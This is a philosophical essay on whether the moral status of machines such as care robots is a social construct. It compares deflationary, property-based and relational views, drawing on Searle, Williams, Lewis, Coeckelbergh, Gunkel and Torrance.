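# Is the Moral Status of Machines a Social Construct, and Can Claims About It Be True?

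## What does it mean to call moral status a social construct?

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, which gives others moral reasons to treat it in certain ways on its own account. Philosophers call anything with moral status a moral patient, and adult human beings are the standard example. People have long disagreed about whether animals, fetuses and ecosystems have moral status, and since the early 2000s philosophers have asked the same question about machines.

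Some philosophers hold a deflationary view, on which moral status is nothing beyond people's reasons, dispositions and practices of treating things in certain ways. People ascribe moral status to something when they judge, say or show by their conduct that it has moral status. An ascription such as "this robot matters for its own sake" looks like a report of a fact about the robot, but on the deflationary view it expresses or organises human attitudes. This view is usually summarised as the claim that moral status is a social construct. That phrase covers several claims, some of which hardly anyone would deny.

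### Duties to a thing and duties concerning it

The key words in the definition are "for its own sake". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* distinguishes reasons to treat a being well for its own sake from reasons that come from somewhere else. One of its examples is Immanuel Kant, who thought that animals have no moral status but that people should still avoid cruelty to them, because it may form habits that lead people to mistreat other human beings. This is an indirect duty, meaning that it concerns the animal but people owe it to someone else. Similarly, the duty not to smash a neighbour's window concerns the glass but is owed to the neighbour.

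Conduct alone does not show which kind of duty a person recognises. A follower of Kant and a campaigner for animal rights might treat a dog in exactly the same way all their lives. But if psychologists established that cruelty to dogs has no effect on how people treat one another, the Kantian would lose their reason for avoiding it, while the campaigner would not.

The strength of a duty toward a being doesn't determine the being's moral status either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it may be worse for a parent to kill his own child than to kill a stranger's, yet the two children have the same moral status. The parent has an extra reason that comes from the relationship. Similarly, someone who promises a dying friend to look after the friend's roses takes on a real duty, but the roses gain no moral status from it. The reasons that make up moral status are impartial,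 meaning that every moral agent has them, whatever that agent's ties to the being.

Moral status may come in degrees. A fingernail has none, so nobody needs a reason to cut it and throw it away. Doing the same to a being with even very low moral status would require some justification. Many philosophers add that a person who ignores the reasons against such treatment wrongs the being itself. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their total effect on welfare, can do without this claim. For them, a being has moral status if its welfare must be counted in the total.

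### The usual starting point, and three cases

Most discussions start from the property-based view, on which a thing has moral status because of its own features. Candidates range from autonomy, which for Kant was the capacity to set oneself ends by reasoning, to sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. The choice of feature greatly affects who qualifies, since infants and most animals lack autonomy, but the arguments all have the same form. One premise states which feature confers moral status, and another states that a particular thing has it. For example, whatever can suffer has moral status, and dogs can suffer, so dogs have moral status. If both premises are true, anyone who denies the conclusion is mistaken, either about ethics or about dogs. On this view, people who ascribe moral status to something are recognizing a status it already has.

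Three cases test the picture in different places:

- A care robot works on the ward of a nursing home, where it fetches things, chats with residents and makes a distressed sound when someone hits it. Nobody has good evidence that it feels anything.
- A dog lives with a family. It can feel pain, whatever the family thinks of it.
- A mountain is sacred to the people who live below it. They pray to it and would regard a mine on its slopes as an injury to the mountain itself, though as far as anyone can tell it has no experiences.

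If sentience is what counts, the dog has moral status, the mountain has none, and the robot's status depends on its inner workings. But people may treat all three as mattering for their own sakes without consulting any theory of sentience. The deflationary view starts from this behaviour.

### Three claims in one phrase

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) recommends reading any claim that something is socially constructed as "X socially constructs Y", then asking what X and Y are and how X produces Y. For moral status, Y might be the practice of ascribing it, the concept of it, or the status itself.

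The practice of ascribing moral status is socially constructed in a causal sense. X causally constructs Y if X brings Y into existence, keeps it in existence or controls its typical features. People ascribe moral status as they do partly because of upbringing, religion, law and commerce, and they would ascribe it differently under other institutions.

The claim that the concept of moral status is a social construct is also modest, since people devised it, as they devised every other concept. Most philosophical discussion of moral status as a distinct concept dates only from the 1970s.

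The deflationary view makes a much stronger claim, about the status itself. On this view, a thing's having moral status just is people's holding certain attitudes towards it or having agreed to treat it in certain ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general relation constitutive construction: X constitutively constructs Y if nothing could be a Y without X's conceptual or social activity regarding it. A cocktail party meets this condition, because part of being a cocktail party is that people think of it as one. A watch does not, because although people's ideas cause watches to exist, an object with the same inner workings could in principle have existed without anyone making it or thinking about it.

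Even this definition is a little weaker than the deflationary view that moral status is nothing beyond recognition. A philosopher might hold that a being has moral status only if it can suffer and some community also recognises it. Recognition would then be necessary for moral status, but so would the capacity to suffer.

The robot illustrates how these claims differ. Suppose that the nursing home residents have come to treat it as a moral patient. They apologise when they bump into it and protest when a visitor kicks it. Suppose also that social factors fully explain this behaviour: the manufacturer gave the robot large eyes and a soft voice, the staff introduce it by name, and many of the residents are lonely. The practice then has social causes, and the concept that the residents apply is a human invention. Now assume, for the sake of argument, that the property-based view is correct and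 that sentience is the relevant property. If the robot feels nothing, it has no moral status and the residents are wrong, even if their mistake is natural. If it does feel pain, it has moral status and would keep it even if every resident lost interest. The practice has the same causes and the concept has the same origin in both cases, but the robot's status does not consist in anyone's attitudes in either. Those social facts therefore cannot establish the deflationary view by themselves.

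Much of the debate in the "science wars" was about whether the many social influences on a scientific theory show that the facts it describes are social constructs too. People invented the concept of an electron, but it does not follow that they invented electrons.

Social causes can still be relevant. If the residents would ascribe moral status to any machine with large eyes, whether or not it could feel, then their ascriptions are poor evidence that this machine has it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes the strategy as undermining an intuition by tracing it to a process that there is no reason to think reliable. Such an argument removes support for a belief, but it does not show that the belief is false or settle what moral status consists in.

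The dog example raises a further difficulty for the deflationist. Everyone knows that licences exist because authorities issue them, so a dog's being licensed is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an overt construction. If the dog's moral status is a construct, it is presumably a covert one, since people who think it wrong to torment a dog generally think they are responding to the dog. The deflationist therefore cannot easily claim that dependence on people is part of the meaning of "moral status", as it may be part of the meaning of "cocktail party". The philosopher Paul Boghossian has raised a similar doubt about the construction of electrons and mountains, asking whether it isn't part of the concept of such things that people did not make them.

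There is a reply. Competent speakers can be badly wrong about what their words pick out. People talked about water long before anyone knew its chemical composition, and they were talking about H2O all the same. Perhaps investigation will reveal that talk of moral status has been about a pattern in human practice all along. I see nothing incoherent in this

 reply, but it turns the deflationary view into a purported discovery, and a discovery needs evidence beyond the meanings of words.

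### Two senses of "objective"

People who call moral status a construct are usually contrasting it with something objective. Searle (2006) argues in *Social Ontology* that the word "objective" has two senses, and he uses money as his main example of something that is objective in one sense but not the other.

Something is objective in the ontological sense, which concerns how things exist, if it exists independently of anyone's attitudes and feelings. Mountains and molecules are objective in this sense. Pains are not, because a pain exists only while some subject feels it. Money is not either, because a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill only because people collectively accept it as one.

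A claim is objective in the epistemic sense, which concerns knowledge, if one can find out whether it is true without relying on the attitudes of whoever is judging. It is objective in this sense that Rembrandt was born in 1606, but whether he was a better painter than Rubens is, on the usual view, a matter of opinion. Claims about money are also objective in this sense, since someone who takes a twenty-dollar bill for a worthless scrap of paper is mistaken. In Searle's words, "ontological subjectivity does not preclude epistemic objectivity".

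The distinction also matters for the property-based view. A dog's pain is ontologically subjective because it exists only in the dog's experience, but it does not depend on what any human observer thinks about it. For moral status, the useful concept is therefore stance-dependence, which is narrower than dependence on minds. A claim is stance-dependent if its truth depends on the attitudes, choices or agreements of some person or group. For example, "this bill is worth twenty dollars" is stance-dependent, unlike "this dog is in pain".

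One person can misjudge a price, but it is much harder to see how a whole community could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the fact that a diamond is made of carbon with the fact that it is worth $1000. Everyone could be wrong about the carbon, but if everyone thought the diamond was worth more, it would be worth more. This matters in ethics because whole societies have denied moral status to foreigners, women and disabled people, and most people now want to say that those societies were wrong.

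### Positions on moral truth

The property-based view is a view about which things have moral status and why. It leaves open what sort of claim an ascription is, and whether any such claim is true. Metaethics, the study of the nature of moral judgement, deals with that, and five of its positions matter here:

- Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true, and true independently of anyone's attitudes.
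- Error theory is the view that moral claims try to state facts and all fail, because there are no such facts.
- Expressivism is the view that moral claims chiefly express attitudes for or against things and do not describe facts.
- Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or community.
- Constructivism is the view that moral truths are fixed by what follows from the standpoint of valuing or reasoning agents.

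The labels can cause confusion. An error theorist and a deflationist may both deny that a robot's moral status is a feature of the robot, but the error theorist concludes that nothing has moral status, whereas someone who calls it a construct can think it is as real as money. Not all expressivists want to abolish talk of moral truth, and most of those now writing aim to vindicate everyday moral practice, according to van Roojen's *Expressivism* (2015). Relativism differs from the observation that societies disagree about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) treats that observation as an empirical thesis, and one can accept it while holding that some of the societies are mistaken.

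Constructivism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) presents it, holds that truths about right and wrong depend on what rational agents *would* agree to under specified conditions. Its name is the most misleading of the five, because the view does not claim that a society's practices make things right or wrong. Much of its appeal is the prospect of truths that are independent of people's actual judgements. If the view can provide such truths, an entire community could be wrong about the dog's moral status.

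### From construction to subjectivity

Calling moral status a construct often serves as a step towards a further conclusion, that nobody can be right or wrong about what has it. The inference runs as follows:

1. Moral status is a social construct.
2. Whatever is a social construct is subjective.
3. So no claim about moral status is objectively true.

The argument works only if its words keep the same meaning throughout. Step 1 is true if it is about the practice or the concept, but the robot case shows that this alone implies nothing about the status itself. If step 1 is about the status, it is the deflationary view and needs its own defence.

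Step 2 has a similar problem. If "subjective" is meant in the ontological sense, the step is close to a definition, and the conclusion is only that moral status depends on people's attitudes, which the deflationist has already asserted. The more striking conclusion, that there is nothing to be mistaken about, requires the epistemic sense. But money is a counterexample to step 2 in that sense, so anyone who defends the inference has to find a difference between moral status and money that makes it impossible to be mistaken about moral status.

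## Is moral status anything more than people's reasons and dispositions?

The deflationary view depends on two claims. The first is that moral status reduces to reasons. On this claim, someone who has said which reasons people have to treat a dog well for its own sake has said everything there is to say about its moral status. The second is that these reasons are subjective, because they depend on what people want or are disposed to care about. A philosopher can accept the first claim and reject the second, and the arguments for them are quite different.

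### Reducing moral status to reasons

In *Moral Status*, David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum first define something as having moral status if and only if moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and have those obligations for its sake. They then add to the definition that only beings with interests, for whom things can go well or badly, can have moral status. With this addition, "dogs have moral status" means that dogs have interests and that people have obligations, based on those interests, about how they treat dogs.

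The short definition allows for obligations to the sacred mountain for its own sake. The longer one excludes them unless the mountain has interests, and DeGrazia and Millum argue that only sentient beings do. They would say that any duty to leave the mountain alone comes from the interests of the people who hold it sacred. Likewise, the care robot has moral status on their account only if it is sentient.

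Both definitions are reductive, so they don't require the dog to have a property of moral status in addition to its pain and the obligations its pain creates. Similarly, statements about the average family are about real families and their children, and don't require the average family to exist as one more family.

The concept of moral status then starts to look unnecessary. In *The Status of Moral Status* (2011), Benjamin Sachs recommends that philosophers stop using the term. He considers three readings of claims about moral status, on which they state no further fact about an individual, state a further fact, or express an attitude. He argues that on each reading, other words would convey the same thing more clearly.

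An example shows why this is plausible. Suppose someone says that researchers may not use mice in painful experiments because mice have moral status. If "mice have moral status" means that there are reasons not to hurt mice for their own sake, the explanation nearly repeats the conclusion. If it states some further fact, the speaker needs to explain what that fact is and why it should matter to researchers, when the pain of the mice already seems to matter. And if it expresses concern for mice, the speaker could express that concern without mentioning moral status.

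Oscar Horta argued in 2017 that the concept of moral status is unnecessary and misleading. As Clarke and Savulescu (2021) explain in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, he worries that talk of moral status can give people a false picture of how to behave towards particular individuals in particular circumstances. Some writers use the term to mean only that a being's interests deserve consideration, and Horta thinks it then adds only confusion. Others use it to say that beings with more sophisticated minds have a higher status, so that their interests count for more than equally strong interests of other beings. This second usage allows for what Horta calls a status monster, a being with such superior capacities that its interests would outweigh everyone else's combined. This problem comes from ranking beings by status, so it does not affect someone who says only that dogs have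 moral status.

DeGrazia and Millum reply that the concept is convenient, since one claim can replace three, and that it captures the general idea of mattering inherently. *Against Moral Intrinsicalism* (Delon, 2015) similarly treats moral status as a placeholder for the obligations that people have towards a being, drawing on the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, who called it a tool. A placeholder is useful when people don't know the details. A new nurse who meets the care robot may not know what treating it well would involve, or which of its features could matter, but she can still ask whether it has moral status.

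Clarke and Savulescu mention a more ambitious reply, that the concept of moral status explains how a being's non-moral properties relate to people's obligations. The dog can feel pain, so it has moral status, so people have obligations to it. A reductionist will answer that the middle step explains nothing, because the dog's capacity for pain accounts for the obligations directly. The modest reply seems to be enough. Nobody proposes to give up the word "fragile", even though it sums up how a glass would behave if it fell and the structure of the glass explains that behavior.

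Claims about moral status could be true even if they add nothing to claims about people's reasons and dispositions. "The box holds a dozen eggs" means the same as "the box holds twelve eggs", and it is still true if there are twelve eggs in the box.

### Why the reduction is neutral on objectivity

Under the reduction, the dog's moral status consists in reasons that people have. Those reasons may still come from the dog's pain, regardless of how anyone feels about it.

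DeGrazia and Millum hold a view of this kind. They imagine someone beating to death a bird that belongs to nobody and has attacked nobody, where the attacker can be sure that no one else will ever find out. The beating harms no owner and upsets no one who cares about animals, so they conclude that it is wrong because of what it does to the bird. This is an ordinary property-based view, stated in terms of obligations.

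Reducing moral status to people's reasons leaves open whether it depends on their attitudes, though the phrase "people's reasons" makes this easy to miss. A reason is mine if it counts for or against something I might do or believe, but it need not depend on my attitudes. The evidence that the earth is round gives everyone a reason to believe that it is, including people who would prefer it to be flat.

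So the argument for subjectivity depends entirely on the second claim. The reduction helps the deflationist a little by shifting the question from the dog's properties to reasons for action. It would be strange if a hidden property of a dog depended on human attitudes, but less strange if reasons for action did, because they are supposed to guide people, and an influential theory holds that they depend on what people care about.

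### Williams on reasons and motivation

Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, distinguishes two interpretations of the statement that someone has a reason to do something. The statement is true on the internal interpretation only if the action would serve some motive the person has, while on the external interpretation it can be true whatever the person's motives are. Williams thinks that external statements are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else.

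Roughly, Williams's theory is that a person has a reason to do something if sound deliberation from their existing motives could lead them to do it. Those motives include loyalties, emotional reactions and dispositions to evaluate things, as well as desires, and they need not be selfish. Deliberation can reveal new reasons, partly by letting people imagine what an outcome would be like. It isn't sound if it relies on a false belief, so a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it.

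Williams argues for this from the way reasons explain actions. If something is a reason for a person to act, the person must be able to act for that reason. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he join the army, as all his male ancestors did, but he hates everything about military life. An external reason for Owen to enlist would exist even though he had no motive to do so, so it could not by itself explain his enlisting. He would first have to believe that he had this reason, and gain a new motive by believing it. He would also have to reach the belief by deliberating correctly, not just by being moved by his family's speeches. But deliberation has to start from some motive. If sound deliberation from one of Owen's present motives leads to enlisting, his reason is internal. If none of them leads there, Williams cannot see how Owen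 could reach the new motive rationally.

Suppose a man kicks his dog whenever he is in a bad mood. He knows it hurts the dog, and no amount of clear thinking from his present motives would lead him to stop. On Williams's view, he has no reason to stop. Other people can still call him cruel, or say that things would be better if he changed, but Williams regards the further charge that he is irrational as "bluff".

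This is hard to reconcile with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of moral status, which includes impartiality. If the dog's pain gives this man no reason, it does not give every agent a reason, and by that standard the dog seems to have no moral status. The deflationist can avoid this result by saying that the dog has moral status for some people and not for others.

One can also resist the argument at an earlier step. Williams makes no assumption about how a person's reasons relate to what the person ought to do, and obligations may not depend on motives the way reasons in his sense do. Philippa Foot raised this possibility, and Michael Smith sets out her argument in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). If a man should catch the noon train because he wants to go home, this stops being true when he no longer wants to.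 But a man who is cruel has acted as he shouldn't, even if kindness would have served none of his desires or interests. If moral status reduces to obligations like the one to be kind, the dog keeps its status whatever its owner wants.

Foot's comparison with etiquette shows the limits of this reply. Etiquette says that people should answer a third-person letter in the third person, and this rule applies even to those who don't care about etiquette. Yet the rule exists only because people adopted it. A "should" can therefore apply to people regardless of their desires and still depend on their society's practices.

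### Lewis on value

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, reprinted from a 1989 symposium), David Lewis gives a parallel account of value. He holds that, roughly, something of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions.

*What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) explains the details of Lewis's account. To value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when a person is imaginatively acquainted with the thing in question. How many people "we" covers depends on how widely the relevant dispositions are shared, and a speaker who calls something valuable may be speaking only for himself.

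Lewis calls his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of attitudes. People can still be wrong about what is valuable, because they can be wrong about what they would value if they imagined it properly. The theory appealed to Lewis partly because it needs no special facts about value beyond facts about human psychology.

A theory of this type also offers a solution to a puzzle that Smith describes. Three claims look plausible:

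- Moral judgements express beliefs.
- Making a moral judgement is necessarily connected in some way with having a motive to act on it.
- Motives consist partly of desires.

Together the three claims imply a necessary connection between a belief and a desire, although believing that the world is a certain way seems distinct from wanting something. A dispositional theory reconciles them by making the belief a belief about what one would desire in suitable conditions. When the owner of a dog judges that it would be wrong to hurt it, she is judging that she would want not to hurt it if she were thinking clearly. This supports dispositional theories but is far from proving them, because philosophers have rejected each of the three claims, as expressivists do the first.

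Moral status also requires more than value. As Delon notes, the Mona Lisa may be valuable beyond its usefulness, but nobody owes the painting anything. Nolan argues that Lewis's theory of value does not by itself explain duties beyond pursuing what is valuable. To adapt the theory, a deflationist therefore has to replace valuing with an attitude closer to recognising an obligation, such as a disposition to treat a thing well for its own sake.

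### A schema for the deflationary view

The result is the following schema:

*x has moral status for S if and only if S has, or under conditions C would have, a disposition to treat x well for x's own sake.*

Here x is the thing in question, S is a person or group, and C is a set of conditions, such as knowing all the relevant facts. The words "for x's own sake" exclude the Kantian who is kind to dogs only to stay kind to people. S need never have met x, because a disposition can exist without being triggered, just as a glass can be fragile and never break.

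The schema can't be used to decide whether anything has moral status until someone chooses S and C. Suppose the woman who runs the nursing home owns the care robot. The robot feels nothing, but she thinks its distress sound is a sign of something like pain, and she would stop a visitor from kicking it even if the kick couldn't damage it and wouldn't upset any resident.

| S | C | What S would do | Moral status for S? |
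|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Her present beliefs | Protect the robot for its own sake | Yes |
| The owner | Full information: she learns that a pressure sensor triggers the sound and that the robot feels nothing | Protect it only as equipment | No |
| The night porter | His present beliefs | Kick it out of his way | No |
| Everyone in the home | Their present beliefs | Most residents would protect it for its own sake, and most staff would not | Depends on how many must agree |

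A different owner might learn the same facts and remain just as protective. The robot would then have moral status for her even though she was fully informed. Since the facts about the robot are the same in both cases, the difference in verdict comes entirely from the owners.

It is also unclear what counts as a whole community's disposition. If every member has to share it, one indifferent porter can deprive the robot of moral status in the home, and one man who enjoys kicking dogs can deprive dogs of theirs. If a majority is enough, the robot might lose its status when a few residents move out.

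The verdicts don't contradict one another, since each is about a different S or C. But when the owner tells the porter that the robot matters, he thinks he is disagreeing with her. If both are only reporting their own dispositions, it is not obvious what they disagree about.

The schema also leaves unclear what it means to treat a robot well. The owner can keep it clean and in good repair, but she could do that for a car. If treating something well means serving its interests, only things with interests can satisfy the schema, and status depends on more than S's attitudes. A deflationist who wants status to depend on attitudes alone needs another meaning for "well".

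A further question is whether the schema captures what people mean when they say that something matters. Lewis challenged his critics to describe in detail something valuable that we are not disposed to value, or something worthless that we are. In *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, Svavarsdóttir (2020) responds with the example of caring about having extremely clean and neat surroundings while doubting that this is of great value. The robot's owner might likewise learn everything about it, go on protecting it, and conclude that she is being sentimental. Lewis can reply that she doesn't value the robot if she wishes that she cared less. But she might be happy to be sentimental and still doubt that the robot matters.

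Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not successfully defended his theory as an analysis of the ordinary concept of value. She suggests that its supporters could instead present it as a proposal to reform the concept. Deflationists about moral status could do the same, but they would then be recommending a new use for the term and could no longer claim to have discovered what moral status was all along.

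### Vicious dispositions and ideal conditions

The main objection to dispositional accounts is that people's actual dispositions may be vicious. Clarke and Savulescu point out that most ordinary members of slave-owning societies would have denied that all adult humans have equal moral status. If S is the slaveholders in such a society, C is their actual beliefs, and they had no disposition to treat enslaved people well for the enslaved people's own sake, the schema implies that enslaved people had no moral status for them, and that a slaveholder who said so would have been telling the truth. But Clarke and Savulescu hold that such societies ought to have treated all adults as equals because all adults were in fact equals.

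The treatment of animals raises the same problem. Delon describes how people name and cherish pet mice, handle laboratory mice carefully before killing them, and destroy mice they regard as pests. If people's actual dispositions determine moral status, these mice differ in status even though they may be equally capable of suffering. Delon thinks some relationships do affect moral status, but he also quotes the philosopher Lori Gruen's warning about grounds such as popularity and social prejudice, which people have long used to exclude outsiders.

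Deflationists usually reply by idealising. They count the dispositions S would have under better conditions, such as knowing the facts, reasoning consistently and vividly imagining what others go through. Many defences of slavery would fail under these conditions. Aristotle held that some people lack the capacity for significant deliberation and foresight and are therefore natural slaves, and later apologists relied on theories of racial difference that had no evidence behind them. A slaveholder who acted on such beliefs resembles the man with the bottle of petrol. Idealisation also helps with the bird that someone beats to death in secret, because it counts how people would respond if they knew about the beating.

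Yet better information and imagination may not make people kinder. A man who torments a dog for fun may know exactly what the dog feels, and imagining its pain may be what he enjoys. If his desires are consistent, idealisation won't change them, and the dog will still have no moral status for him. A deflationist might accept this result for one man, but it is much harder to accept for a whole community of people like him.

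Lewis denied that his theory quite implies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he admitted that "it comes too close for comfort". One way to block the implication is to let S stand for people as they actually are. Dogs would then matter even in a world where everyone enjoyed tormenting them, because we would be judging that world by our own dispositions. But people in that world could do the same, and say just as truly that dogs do not matter in ours.

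The deflationist could instead build morality into C, so that only the dispositions of kind or just people count. This excludes the tormentor but undermines the schema's intended explanation. If kind people are those who respond properly to whatever matters for its own sake, then we need to know what matters before we can say whose dispositions count. Unlike a property-based view, the schema doesn't specify what matters. Constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard hope to avoid both problems by finding conditions that every valuing agent is already committed to.

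Idealisation also weakens the social side of the view. The care robot's moral status looked like a human construct because the residents apologised to it and the owner was fond of it. Under demanding enough conditions, these attitudes are at best evidence of how the same people would respond if they knew everything about the robot, and one of the first things they would want to know is whether it can feel.

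## Do relationships, and not inner properties, settle what a robot is owed?

On the property-based view, the care robot's moral status depends on whether it can feel or has some other feature of its own. On the relational view, moral status arises from how people encounter, speak of and live with a thing. Suppose a resident greets the robot every morning and worries when it goes away for repair. A relationist holds that the question of the robot's status comes up within her relationship with it and that she has to answer it there, so her concern is not a guess about its circuits.

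### Status that grows

In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Mark Coeckelbergh (2013) starts from a gap between what people think about robots and how they treat them. Most people say that robots have no moral status. Yet elderly people stroke and talk to Paro, a care robot shaped like a baby seal, even though they usually know it is a machine. A defender of the property-based view can call this a mistake, but Coeckelbergh thinks that reply makes their behaviour look irrational without helping us understand it.

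Coeckelbergh's alternative starts from the idea that a thing cannot be understood apart from its relations. But he thinks a theory that simply replaced properties with relations would be just as dogmatic, since people can also doubt which relations exist and which matter. He therefore focuses on the relation between the person who ascribes moral status and the thing they ascribe it to. How a thing appears to someone depends on that person's language, habits and culture. By the time a resident wonders about the care robot's status, the staff already call it "it" or "she", the management has bought it as equipment, and other residents have encouraged the friendship or laughed at it. Coeckelbergh says moral status "grows" out of such relations, because nobody fully controls them. In later work he gives speech a central role in this process.

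In *The Rights of Machines*, David Gunkel also discusses treating care robots as mere tools or as companions, and finds neither option entirely satisfactory. Nicholas Barrow (2022) explains in *Thinking unwise* that Gunkel draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins when the "face" of another person makes a demand on me, before I have worked out what kind of being the other is. Levinas had only human beings in mind, but Gunkel drops that restriction and holds that "anything might take on a face". He then sets aside which properties a robot has and asks how people ought to respond to it.

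Coeckelbergh also extends Levinas's idea beyond human beings, but he thinks a face-to-face meeting is too narrow a focus, because how the robot appears to one resident also depends on social, technological, spiritual and spatial relations that existed before they met. He worries that Gunkel's discussion of the face could stay too close to philosophical texts, when much of what people know about robots comes from handling and living with them. According to Barrow, Coeckelbergh complains that Gunkel leaves it up to us to decide who has moral standing. Coeckelbergh instead thinks people's moral outlook changes only when their wider way of life does. He doubts that relations with robots will ever involve the kind of demand Levinas described.

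It isn't obvious that either Gunkel or Coeckelbergh holds the deflationary view. Paul Showler (2024), in *The Moral Status of Social Robots*, reads relationism as methodological advice to examine the history and social setting of an ascription of moral status instead of looking for a property that confers it. This advice leaves open what moral status consists in. Barrow discusses a bolder, deflationary version, suggested by the philosopher Kestutis Mosakas, on which moral status is a "construct" that merely sums up different agents' reasons and dispositions. Barrow thinks this version misrepresents Gunkel, who asks how people ought to respond to robots as well as how they do. Coeckelbergh is harder to classify, because he writes that a thing's moral status is not independent of human subjectivity and that what matters morally is how the thing appears, which sound like claims about moral status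 itself.

### Disagreement over which property counts

Relationists have three main arguments against the property-based view. One is that nobody can say which property counts. Gunkel describes the history of moral philosophy as a long dispute over candidates such as reason, speech, consciousness and the capacity to suffer. Coeckelbergh adds that there is no "Book of Values" in which to look up the answer. Showler gives the example of a religious fundamentalist who thinks that only beings with souls matter. Most people think a dog's capacity for pain is a good reason not to kick it, but the fundamentalist considers that capacity irrelevant, and it is unclear what anyone could say to change his mind.

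A realist can reply that one side may be right even when people disagree. Physicians once disagreed about whether cholera spread through air or water, and it spread through water all the same. This reply is correct but of limited use, because physicians could trace an outbreak to a pump, and there is no similar way to settle a dispute about souls and suffering.

People can make progress without a complete list of the properties that count. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) propose a Difference Test, which says that anyone who gives one being more moral consideration than another should be able to point to a relevant difference between them. Skin colour and place of birth are not relevant differences. If a man protects his own dog and torments a stray that feels pain just as keenly, he needs to explain what makes the stray different. He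 might point to his relationship with his own dog, and a relationist may ask who decides which differences are relevant. But Coeckelbergh accepts that some ascriptions of moral status are better than others, so he also needs a way to tell good grounds from bad ones.

Steve Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, gives a reason to choose the capacity to suffer or be satisfied as the property that matters morally. Conscious experiences often feel good or bad. The hum of a fan is mildly irritating, and some people enjoy the mixed sensations of a plunge into a cold sea more than others do. Such experiences contribute to how well a life goes, and ethics is centrally about how actions affect the well-being of others. This argument shows that the choice isn't arbitrary, though it won't convince someone who thinks a mine could injure the sacred mountain even if the mountain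 feels nothing.

### Detecting the property in another being

Gunkel next argues that even if everyone agreed that suffering is what counts, nobody can observe another being's suffering directly. People infer a dog's pain from its yelps, but Simroid, a robot for training dentists, also cries out when students "hurt" it. Gunkel adds that if engineers built a machine that really felt pain to prove that machines can have moral status, they might wrong the machine by building it.

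Torrance replies with the example of a robot gardener whose owner regularly treats it badly. The robot gives convincing signs of distress whenever its mowing or weeding falls short of her standards. Is it really in distress, and is it all right for her to treat it this way? As Torrance describes social relationism, both answers emerge from the attitudes that society develops towards robots, and there is nothing further for society to get right. A realist holds that society could be wrong about both.

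Torrance compares the question of whether a robot feels anything with the question of whether a distant planet has life. Astrobiologists may disagree about what evidence would establish that a planet has life, but it either does or doesn't, whatever they believe. He also imagines a future convention at which robots debate whether human beings are conscious. Some of the robots insist that there is no fact of the matter beyond what robots come to believe. Torrance thinks a human listener would find this absurd, because few things are more certain to us than that we feel pleasure and pain. He concludes that people should likewise accept that there is a fact about whether robots feel anything.

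If people wrongly think that millions of robots can suffer, they may spend resources on needs that don't exist while human beings go without. If they wrongly think that the robots can't suffer, they may inflict suffering on a vast scale. Torrance doubts that a social-relational view can make sense of either error.

He also thinks investigation could make progress, and he lists eleven conditions scientists might check, including whether a machine has a structure resembling the neural basis of consciousness, whether it maintains itself as a living organism does, whether it went through something like a childhood, and whether it can report on its own experience under rigorous testing. He expects disagreement about the list, and he notes that realism might still hold even if no such procedure were available.

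He is right that a fact can exist even if it is hard to know. Nobody will ever know how many birds were flying over Paris at noon on January 1, 1500, but there was some number of them. But the realist's case still has two gaps.

One problem is that the question of whether a machine feels pain may have no settled meaning. Gunkel cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that nobody can make a computer that feels pain because people have not settled what pain is. This is separate from the problem that pain is hidden from observers. A biologist can know everything about how a virus works and still be unsure whether to call it alive, because "alive" has no settled use for such cases. Likewise, if "pain" has no settled use for machines, even complete knowledge of the care robot might not tell us whether it feels pain. This is much less of a problem for the dog, because its behaviour, nerves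 and evolutionary history are so similar to ours.

The other gap is between suffering and moral status. Torrance acknowledges that someone might be a realist about whether the gardener is in distress but not about how its owner should treat it. A deflationist can agree that a dog's pain is real whatever anyone thinks of it, and still say that it matters only because people care. The comparison with distant planets doesn't address this position, so Torrance needs his argument about well-being. The deflationist will then ask why well-being gives people a reason to act even if they don't care about it.

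Coeckelbergh responds differently to the problem of detection, by rejecting the demand for certainty. Torrance had pointed out that this demand comes from the tradition of René Descartes, which Coeckelbergh was trying to leave behind, and Coeckelbergh agreed. He says that people who live with another being have knowledge of it, much of it tacit. But this weakens his own objection to the property-based view. If knowledge doesn't require certainty, then people who live with dogs know that dogs feel pain, and that premise of the property-based argument is secure. The residents' familiarity with the care robot may not give them similar knowledge. They know how it behaves and how they feel about it, but as Torrance says, a machine that lacks sentience cannot gain it by convincingly appearing to be in pain.

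### Properties found after the decision

The third argument concerns the order of events. On the property-based view, people should first find out what a being is like and then decide how to treat it. Gunkel thinks that people instead credit a being with the important properties as a result of dealing with it. In a phrase that Barrow quotes, Gunkel calls properties the "a posteriori product of extrinsic social interactions". Showler describes a related example from joint work by Coeckelbergh and Gunkel. Once people have named a dog and it has become one of the family, they would be horrified at the thought of eating it, although they eat other animals that they never named. Exclusion can work the same way. Descartes classed animals with machines, and Gunkel argues that the word "machine" has since become a means of excluding things from moral concern.

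Plausibly, people often come to believe that an animal has feelings only after they form a relationship with it. But if people believe a dog has feelings only after they take it in, it doesn't follow that the dog acquires feelings then. Relationships may even be how people discover an animal's feelings, as when someone who looks after pigs for a winter notices fears and preferences that a visitor would miss.

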